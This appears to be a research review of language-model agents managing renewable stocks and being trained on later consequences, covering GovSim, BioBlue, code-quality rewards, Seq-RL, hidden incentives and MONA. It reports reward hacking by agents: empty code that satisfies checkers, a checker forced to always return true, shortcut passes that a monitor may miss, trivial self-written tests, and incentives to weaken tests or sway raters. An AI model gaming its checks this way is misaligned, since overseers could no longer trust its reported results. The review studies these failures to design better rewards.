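A coding agent isn't told how hard its program has become to change, so it may do damage only because nothing measures it. Researchers can remove this explanation by having a language model manage a stock of fish or potatoes and telling it the size of the stock before every decision. If the model still runs the stock down, the cause is something other than hidden damage. Unlike a cracked part, these stocks regrow, so an agent that notices a decline early can reverse it.

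### A harvest that lasts and one that doesn't

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its main scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the fishers take a total harvest $H$ from the stock $S_t$, and whatever is left doubles, up to the limit:

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(100,\; 2(S_t - H)\right)$$

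Five fishers share a stock of 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave after each harvest doubles. If each takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at this rate forever. If one of them takes 11 tons instead, the remaining 49 tons grow back to only 98.

| Stock at the start of month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest of 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
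| Total harvest of 51 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 |

In month 6 the fishers want 51 tons and find only 38. If they take it all, their total catch will be 293 tons, compared with 600 in a year of taking 50 a month. The decline is easy to miss at first, and about half of it happens in the last month. It is also easier to fix early. In month 2, the fishers can refill the lake by taking 48 tons instead of 50. By month 6, they have to stop fishing for a month and take only 26 tons in the next, giving up 74 tons over the two months.

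One fisher's incentive differs from the group's. When the stock is below what it needs to refill the lake, a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month. A sole owner would get both tons. One of five fishers who share equally gets only 0.4 of a ton, so leaving the fish makes sense only if the others do the same. An agent can therefore empty the lake because it forecasts badly, or because it forecasts well and expects the others to take the fish anyway.

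### GovSim in 2024

In GovSim, five copies of the same model choose their harvests privately, then see each other's catches and discuss what to do. A run lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a shared pasture and factories that pollute a river. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the three scenarios.

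| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total harvest per agent (ideal: 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The other nine models never lasted 12 months either. Most of these failures look nothing like the slow decline in the fishing example. The Llama-3-70B agents harvested a total of 20 each, which is 100 for the group, so they took the whole stock in the first month, before there was any decline to see or any chance to talk. This shows poor judgement, but not that an agent would ignore a falling stock.

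In most discussions, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable harvest. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, the four models that sometimes succeeded overused the resource by 22% more.

Adding a single sentence helped too, lengthening the average run by four months. Each agent read that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This applies *universalization*, the ethical test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the software calculates that amount, so the agent gets a moral prompt and also a number it would otherwise have to work out. To find out which one helps, researchers would have to give some agents only the number.

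### Reruns with newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included, lasted all 12 months in every run. GPT-4o's 53.3% in the original study was an average that included the two harder scenarios, so the new result isn't clear evidence of progress. GPT-4o-mini's agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. With the universalization sentence, they averaged exactly 10 tons a month for the whole year.

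Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with trash that housemates have to remove before the house becomes unlivable. The arithmetic was the same, but most of the models that had emptied the lake now lasted 12 months. The researchers suggest that the agents try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler possibility is that the models pick large numbers without forecasting, which would keep the house livable but empty the lake.

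The most recent results come from Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which tested eight models on a harsher version of the game. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, but none was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. In two of the three settings, the lake's capacity also shrinks during the run. Half of the groups could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each figure in the table covers 40 runs.

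| Lake's capacity | Lasted 12 months, no laws | Nobody starved, no laws | Lasted 12 months, with laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 72.5% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 20.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

In the original study, 24 of 225 runs (about 11%) lasted 12 months, compared with 29 of 40 (72.5%) in Rehm's standard setting without laws. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models seem much better at managing a full lake. They still fail often, even though five agents need only 35 units a month from a lake that can supply 50.

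The shrinking lake is harder to manage than it looks from the percentages. At a capacity of 56, the sustainable harvest is 28, enough to feed four agents. If five agents share it equally, which works in a full lake, each gets 5.6 and has to draw on savings, so they all starve unless they have saved enough beforehand. If they all eat their fill, the stock goes from 56 to 42 to 14, and the third month's catch is too small to feed all five.

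### Agents that see the problem but vote against the remedy

Rehm's agents often recognised this and proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but they rejected nearly all of them. In the main runs, 17% of proposals were laws whose preview named the member to be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed. A failure to forecast doesn't explain these votes well, since the agents had already proposed a remedy.

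Rehm then took one such law and put versions of it to voters under fixed conditions. The law got 8% of the votes when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round. Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had understood the law. Hiding the victim's name made much less difference than the delay. When the removal was immediate but the preview described the victim only as "1 agent", the law got 15% of the votes.

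This resembles the main problem with slow damage, which is that a harm counts for less because it comes later. But the voters were also less likely to know whom a delayed law would remove. When the ballot named the future victim, support for the delayed law fell from 55% to 33%.

Two changes helped groups on the lake that shrank to 56. Giving the agents more time to reason before proposing and voting raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven of those successes involved removing members. Starting the group with 100 units in a shared treasury raised the share by the same amount, mostly without removing anyone, which shows that a reserve can spare a group that decision. The gain from extra reasoning time suggests that better reasoning helps, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce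 cooperation, so it may not help in every game.

### Drift over a hundred steps

In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), each agent works alone, so there is no conflict between one agent and the group. *BioBlue* tests GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on several simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model receives the current numbers, its latest reward and the full history of the run as text. The February 2026 revision of the paper keeps the same two models, which date from 2024.

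They describe how the tasks differed but don't give failure rates, because they aimed to describe the kinds of failure rather than rank the models.

| Task | Aim | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one bodily measure near its target despite random changes | Rare |
| Renewable stock | Harvest potatoes steadily without stunting their regrowth | Common but moderate |
| Two targets | Keep two independent measures near their targets | Frequent, sometimes extreme |
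| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which earns less as its total grows | Frequent, but less so with a hint to balance |

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, that Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much on the potato task and slowed the regrowth, but never used up the whole stock. GPT-4o-mini harvested too little. In one run the stock reached its maximum of 20, and the model kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation when it could have taken more.

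The failures with two targets were much worse. In one run, GPT-4o-mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and then began consuming too much, which left one measure 227 above its target of 100. In another, it kept raising the amount by 5 until it was consuming more than 300 units at a time, and the measure finished 10,978 above the target. The reward penalised this, and the correct action was to consume nothing and wait, which the same models could do when they had only one target.

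On the diminishing-returns task, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run by giving all 10 units to the first goal for 90 steps in a row. The final totals were 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. If the reward rises with the logarithm of each total, one more unit for the second goal would have raised the reward about seven times as much as one more for the first.

These are chosen examples, and some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different steps and can favour either goal. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could still have reported how many of the ten failed. Without those counts, it is hard to tell how often a model that starts well will later fail.

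### Bad forecasts, habits and group incentives

Weak forecasting is the best explanation for most of the 2024 GovSim failures. Piatti and colleagues tested the models on separate sets of 150 problems. The models' accuracy at calculating the sustainable harvest, when they were told that everyone would take the same amount, accounted for 76% of the variation in how long their groups survived. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also attributes most of the failures to weak reasoning about long-term consequences. The correlation is limited evidence, though, because a stronger model is likely to be better at arithmetic, negotiation and following instructions all at once.

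Forecasting explains less in BioBlue, where the models often started well and failed later. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the current numbers. In one run that fits this closely, Claude 3.5 Haiku's first goal started behind the second, and the model gave it a growing share of the 10 units: 4, 5, 6, 7, then 8. By step 7 this had made the totals almost equal, at 149 and 151, but the model still raised the share to 9 and then 10.

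They also suggest that models fall back on maximising one thing when a task becomes difficult. This fits the overfeeding but not the potato harvest that stayed too low, which copying explains better. Models could have both habits. Researchers could run the same tasks without the history, which the agent doesn't need because each step's prompt already includes the current state. If the drift stopped, that would be strong evidence for copying.

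The failures began long before the models filled the context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once, so a full window is not the cause. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar result from Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. In that test, there was no clear link between when a model broke down and when its window filled. A long history could still affect a model well before it reaches the limit, so these results don't rule out length as a cause.

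BioBlue has only one agent per run, so group incentives can't explain its results, but they could matter in GovSim even when every agent forecasts correctly. *Draining the Energy Commons* offers a way to separate the effects of incentives from those of agents' errors. It compares language models' use of a shared resource with calculated benchmarks for a planner who acts for the whole group and for competent users who act selfishly. If the models use up the resource faster than the selfish users would, selfishness alone can't explain it.

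None of these experiments trained a model on its task. In BioBlue, the reward is a number in the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. The failures therefore show what the models were able and inclined to do after earlier training, but not what a model would learn if training rewarded it for keeping the resource from running out.

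## Training language-model agents on later consequences

To train a language-model agent to avoid slow damage, a trainer can score what the agent leaves behind after each task, much like penalizing a machine's controller for wear. Alternatively, the trainer can make the agent keep working with what it left and reward it for how the later tasks go. This second method doesn't need a good measure of damage, as the first does, but it needs longer runs and some way to tell which earlier action caused a later failure.

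### Adding code quality to the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, added a quality score to the usual reward for passing tests. Their software combines existing code checkers with new ones and looks for faults such as complex functions, unused code and careless error handling. It gives each fault a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and adds the weights up to a total $W$. The quality score and the full reward are

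$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W} \qquad\quad r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of hidden tests that the code passes, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards an answer that contains one well-formed block of code. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term.

| Model | Quality score: without | Quality score: with | Tests passed: without | Tests passed: with |
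|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality rose without any loss of correctness, but the smallest model passed far fewer tests. They also showed raters pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models without revealing which model wrote which. The raters preferred the solution from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 pairs, so the training did more than raise the checkers' scores. But the raters saw only short solutions, and nobody tried to change the code afterwards.

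The formula penalizes the first fault heavily and later ones very little. One fault of weight 1 in otherwise clean code lowers the reward by 0.25. After ten such faults, another lowers it by less than 0.004. In a large program that already has thousands of faults, an agent would have almost no reason to avoid adding more. A trainer could fix this by penalizing the faults that each change adds.

The reward can also favour doing nothing. An empty block of code earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 without passing any tests if the checkers find no fault in it. A solution that passes every test but has one medium fault, with a weight of 2.5, earns only 0.64.

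### Empty programs and satisfied checkers

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded only code quality, and the model began to produce empty code or comments, since an empty file has no faults. They then switched to a weighted average of quality and the share of tests passed, with a reward of −1 for code that doesn't run. They checked maintainability with a type checker, which looks for missing or inconsistent data types, so it covers only a small part of what makes code easy to change.

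*Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, finds that the reinforcement learning methods that avoid this collapse combine quality with correctness. It also warns that a correctness term doesn't rule out unmaintainable code, since a program that handles each test as a special case counts as correct. In one training run it cites, an agent planned to pass by making the function that checks its answers always return "true".

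The same work includes a new experiment that trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a combined reward. Training removed 13.6 and 14.9 maintainability faults per thousand lines, according to an automated checker. Other measures hardly changed. When the trained and original models each generated four samples and kept the one a checker ranked highest, any reduction in code complexity from training was within the margin of error. Human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26. The models seem to have learned mostly how to satisfy the checker. That may do little for later work, since Patel and colleagues found that the usual quality measures didn't predict which code a later agent could extend.

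A trainer can at least withhold quality rewards when an agent fails its task, as Wu and colleagues did when they rewarded tool life only if the robot completed its task. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a gate on coding agents, with small rewards for well-formed actions instead of for quality. The share of tasks that the agent finished and submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4% when they added these rewards directly to the main reward, but rose to a peak of 93.8% when they counted them only if the agent had submitted a real change. The agent still solved only 0.2% of the tasks, the same as before training, so the gate prevented a collapse but didn't teach the agent to fix bugs.

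Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a stricter gate. Their reward is the share of new checks the code passes, but it drops to zero if any test of the program's existing behaviour fails. This protects features built in earlier tasks, but not the program's design.

### Rewards that need constant repair

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models design rewards for coding agents. Their main conclusion is that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because the model keeps finding new ways to score well without doing what people want.

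In one experiment, researchers trained an agent by rewarding code that passed the tests. On three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. The researchers then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised known shortcuts. At regular intervals during training, another agent searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the researchers added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Passes with a shortcut fell to 0.56%, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor also classified the passes for these results, so those counted as shortcut-free include any that used a trick it couldn't recognise.

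Scoring quality with another model creates a different loophole. When a judge model scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, the agent learned to write longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the judge clicked through the working page.

To judge whole programs, the Qwen Team used an agent that inspects the code, writes its own tests and gives an overall score. Given up to four programs, the agent with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge picked the one that passed the most hidden tests in 70.4% of cases. This result doesn't show whether the judge can recognise code that will be easy to change, and the team lists that as an open problem. A repair that removes the cause of a bug and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass the tests, in which case they earn the same pass-or-fail reward.

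One of the team's experiments uses later events. The researchers classified 535,737 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant by how the engineer reacted to the assistant's work, for example by rejecting it or moving on to the next request. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the reactions were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained to avoid the kind of work that engineers rejected solved 59.8% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. But an engineer can only complain about a problem that has already appeared, and a poor design may cause no trouble until long after the conversation ends.

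### Rewarding notes that help later

A trainer can run the later tasks instead of measuring quality, though this also gives the agent a reason to influence later episodes, which carries its own risks. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to notes. The agent attempts three related tasks in a row, such as buying three different products in a simulated shop. After each of the first two, it rewrites a document of useful lessons, which is the only thing that carries over to the next task.

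They reward the two activities separately. Solving task $i$ earns that task's reward $r_i$, while writing the notes after it earns

$$\sum_{j=i+1}^{3} 0.6^{\,j-i}\, r_j .$$

The reward for the notes written after the first task is therefore $0.6\,r_2 + 0.36\,r_3$. If solving tasks and writing notes shared one total reward, an agent that solved the first task and then wrote useless notes would get credit for the notes too. Lu and colleagues also compare each set of notes only with notes written at the same point in other attempts at the same sequence, so they aren't all penalized when the second task is hard.

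The trained model beat the best comparison method by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points in three simulated environments. In one of them, success on the 128 test tasks rose from 83.6% to 87.5%, a gain of five tasks, when the researchers grouped the tasks into sequences of six instead of two. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) uses a related reward, a bonus of 1 when the agent completes a task with a skill it saved during an earlier task.

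Notes are an easy case, because the agent rewrites the whole document each time and can delete a mistake. Mistakes in files, scripts and sent emails are harder to undo.

### Agents that never start afresh

In a *persistent session*, an agent works through a series of tasks while its files, memory or environment carry over. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, removes the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks. In GAIA2, an agent manages email, contacts and a calendar on a simulated phone for up to 20 tasks, and all its changes to the phone persist. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 issues in one software project. The conversation and the agent's own folder persist, and software summarises the older part of the conversation when it gets too long.

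On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started fresh on every task, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower. Some of the harm does not show up in averages. GPT-5.4's average on the coding tasks barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%.

All three models also did less work per task, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens. Some of this was sensible, since an agent that already knows a project doesn't need to read it again. But an agent can also reuse its own mistakes. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched phone contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It left the script in its folder and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 runs with similar scripts, the success rate was 77.2% when the script had a fixed stopping point and 86.7%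 when it checked that it had fetched everything. The researchers didn't assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

The contacts script is an example of slow damage. It may work in the task that creates it, and it fails only when a later task needs contact 131.

When Froger and colleagues let the coding agents keep up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, all three models did worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points below its fresh-start score.

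### How Seq-RL works

Froger and colleagues then trained a model, Muse Glimmer-30B, inside persistent sessions, using a method they call *Seq-RL*. Training on full sessions of 20 to 50 tasks would have been too expensive, so they first ran the original model until it had a history of about 100,000 tokens, and saved the whole state. From each saved state, the agent attempted the next six phone tasks in a row, eight separate times. They trained the model only on these attempts.

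The agent had failed about three-quarters of the tasks in the saved histories, so each run begins with a fair amount of mess. Bellani and colleagues similarly started their pump at random ages.

Each task first gets a local reward:

$$r_i = 0.85\,y_i + 0.15\,\frac{5pq}{4p+q}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The second term gives partial credit. $q$ is the share of the required changes that the agent made, and $p$ falls when it also made extra changes that caused the task to fail. The reward used for training then adds the average result of the later tasks:

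$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15 \cdot \frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j \quad (i < 6), \qquad R_6 = r_6$$

Suppose each local reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the agent completes the first task and two of the next five. The reward for the first task is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. If a careless script from the first task makes one of those two later tasks fail, the reward for the first task drops to 0.88.

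The model learned much more from the same 9,600 tasks in this form. Training on them one at a time, with a fresh start for each, raised its average local reward by only 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555. Seq-RL raised it by 91%, from 0.232 to 0.443. The lower starting score inflates the percentage, but the absolute gain was also almost twelve times as large.

### What the later rewards contributed

The coding benchmark is the hardest test because the training included no software engineering. The table shows the share of coding tasks that each version solved.

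| Training | Fresh start for each task | Persistent session | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks, fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL without rewards for later tasks | – | 39.1% | – |
| Full Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

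Ordinary training did not improve results in persistent sessions, while Seq-RL closed most of the gap. The agent trained with Seq-RL also kept checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per task on testing in persistent sessions, compared with about 1.1 for the original model.

Most of Seq-RL's improvement came from practice with long histories, not from rewards for later consequences. An agent trained on single tasks, each after a long history, received no reward from later tasks but still scored within a point of full Seq-RL. Training on six tasks in a row mainly made the agent more concise. It used 8,700 output tokens per coding task, compared with 14,800 for the agent trained on single tasks with a history.

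Training an agent without the rewards for later tasks tests their effect directly. That agent's solve rate was 2.9 points lower on coding tasks and about 2 points lower on phone tasks. The confidence intervals overlap on all three tests, and Froger and colleagues call this "limited evidence". The experiment shows fairly clearly that an agent can learn to cope with a mess it inherits, but it provides much weaker evidence that rewards for later tasks teach an agent to leave less of a mess.

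### A restored repository and a short horizon

The coding test can't measure accumulated damage to the code. Before each task, the software restores the repository to the version developers had when they originally faced that issue, so a bad design from the third task is gone by the fourth. Only the conversation, the agent's habits and whatever it saved in its own folder carry over. In the phone tests, mistakes in the calendar or contacts do persist. A direct test for code would train agents on sequences of changes like those in SlopCodeBench, where each task starts from the agent's own earlier work.

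Six tasks are also a very small part of a system's life, and the reward gives the later ones little weight. A shortcut might raise the current task's reward by 0.10 and lower the reward of every later task by 0.01. If the agent uses it in the first of 40 tasks, it gains 0.10 on that task and loses a total of 0.39 on the rest. Under the Seq-RL formula, the gain adds 0.085 to the first task's reward and the later losses subtract only 0.0015, so training would favour the shortcut. The sixth task has no later reward, so nothing discourages damage that appears after the sequence ends, as in Pardo and colleagues' example of the agent that jumps into a trap on its last step. A boundary value for the final state would help, but someone would have to estimate the value of a folder of scripts.

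Trivedi and Schmitt found that messy code made agents do more work without making them fail more often. A reward for success on later tasks would miss that damage unless the trainer also penalized the number of tokens the agents used.

### Noise and cost

Rewarding an agent for how later tasks turn out also makes its reward noisier, because those tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to the earlier one. Suppose each task succeeds 40% of the time, mostly by chance, and a careless script lowers the chance of success in one of five later tasks by 10 percentage points. The script lowers the first task's expected reward by 0.003. Luck in the five later tasks typically changes that reward by about 0.03, ten times as much, and the first task's own result changes it by 0.85. Eight attempts from one saved state can't reveal such a small effect, so detecting it takes many sessions.

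Comparing results on the same later task would give a cleaner signal. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) does this for evaluation, giving agents the same task on two versions of a project, one that agents have been changing and one with only the developers' changes, across 1,996 pairs. The difference in success then can't come from one task being harder than the other. A trainer could turn that difference into a reward, but would have to run every later task at least twice.

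Training on long runs already takes more compute. Seq-RL took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for ordinary training on the same tasks. Training on single tasks after a long history took 19,000 and achieved nearly the same accuracy as Seq-RL. Longer runs would also leave fewer examples to learn from. The 230,400 task attempts in this training make 38,400 runs of six tasks, but would make only about 460 runs of 500 tasks, which is how long the machine in the earlier example lasts when run fast.

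A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) lets most changes persist between episodes and makes cleaning up part of the task. For example, an agent that creates a file may have to delete it before it can finish. This takes fewer resources than waiting for later tasks to fail, and it leaves no doubt about who caused the mess. It works only when someone can define a clean state, which is easy for a leftover file but hard for a program's design. Beechey and colleagues still fully reset the phones occasionally, because leftover changes could otherwise make some tasks trivial.

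## The risk in teaching agents to care about later episodes

Rewarding an agent for later episodes gives it a reason to look after its machine or its code, but also to change anything else that affects later scores, including its tests and the people who rate it. Seq-RL, for example, adds 15% of the average result of later tasks to a task's reward. An agent that raises its success in the later tasks by 10 percentage points earns an extra 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, whether it does so by tidying its folder or by weakening the tests for those tasks.

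### Incentives that training hides

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when learners do the second. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. A training method *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hides* it otherwise. If the recommender learns from one click at a time, the incentive to drive readers away is present but hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

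They built two small tasks, called unit tests, to check whether a method hides such incentives. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one easier to predict next time. A learner fails if it accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives its reward at each step.

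| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

The test checks whether the agent ignores future rewards, as its designers intended. Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating earns 1 more at the next step. The agent has a discount factor of 0, so it should defect, and it passes if it does.

Running a machine gently is the same kind of choice. In the earlier example, a gentle episode gives up 1 in earnings to save 1.50 in wear. The owner of a gearbox therefore wants the behaviour that fails this test. A method that removes every incentive to invest in later episodes would remove careful running along with manipulation.

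### How selection reveals them

Ordinary learning almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. PBT is an *outer loop*, a second learning process that works on the results of the first.

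With population-based training (PBT) and a large population, the learners often failed by cooperating, although each one learned only from its current reward. PBT compares the learners' rewards on the last step of each interval. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 on that step and one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so PBT keeps the cooperators. Failure was more likely with larger populations and with shorter intervals, which make PBT select more often.

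PBT had this effect even when it compared the learners after every step. Suppose one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once, and PBT copies it. But after their first step, the defectors earn −0.5 because they defected on the previous step, while the cooperators still earn 0, so PBT soon replaces the defectors. PBT doesn't need to look ahead to do this, because it favours learners whose earlier actions left their environments in good condition.

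Even without an outer loop, a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Q-learning with that discount factor kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agent tended to cooperate when it had just cooperated, so it credited the action with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular first memory and starting state, so it may be rare.

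Selection by people could have the same effect as PBT. If a company tries several versions of an agent for a month and keeps the one that scores best, it may favour a version that has made its users easier to please, even if the company trained every version one task at a time.

### Swapping the learners' environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move each learner to the next copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps the cooperator survive. If there are more copies than steps in a PBT interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

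This reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in the unit tests. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping prevented the problem in every run.

It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see use the service more. With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers also changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall.

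Recommenders trained with PBT changed their readers more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, but only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That is plausible, but changing the readers also makes their clicks easier to predict, so high accuracy may partly be a result of the change.

Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the PBT recommenders changed their readers, and it made the recommenders without PBT learn worse. The copies of the service become less alike as their readers change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next. Worn machines and old software projects would probably cause the same problem, because no two are alike.

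### Credit across episodes by design

The incentives in these experiments were a side effect of the training method. Researchers now give language-model agents credit across episodes on purpose, because it improves their results. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an agent attempts the same task up to three times and, after each attempt, writes down what it learned. The reward for each action is the result of its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the result of the next attempt and 0.36 times the result of the one after that. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11 and 14 percentage points on two puzzle games and by 19 points in a simulated shop.

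Every attempt starts from the same state, so the agent can influence later attempts only through its memory. In a persistent session, it could also change files, tests or what its user expects.

The form of the reward matters too. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. With two episodes, scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and a discount of 0.6 between them, the return for the first episode is

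$$R_1 + 0.6\,(R_2 - R_1) = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.6\,R_2.$$

When an agent is rewarded for improvement, losing a point in the first episode is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.67 points to the second. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, it would have to add more than 1.67. A reward for improvement therefore gives an agent more reason to start badly.

### MONA: judging each step by where it seems to lead

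An agent can also act with the future in mind without receiving any credit for later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the current reward plus all later ones. MONA maximises only

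$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the current step and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a written formula or another model, but must not use what actually happened after the action. To train the agent, the researchers record a run as usual, cut it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and treat each step as a complete episode.

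If an early action sets up a trick, the reward from the trick doesn't reinforce that action. The agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. The approval works like a boundary value at the end of every step, except that it comes from the overseer's judgement instead of later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true future value under that policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future value under the expert's policy.

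MONA was tested on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests didn't count towards the step of writing them. The model scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

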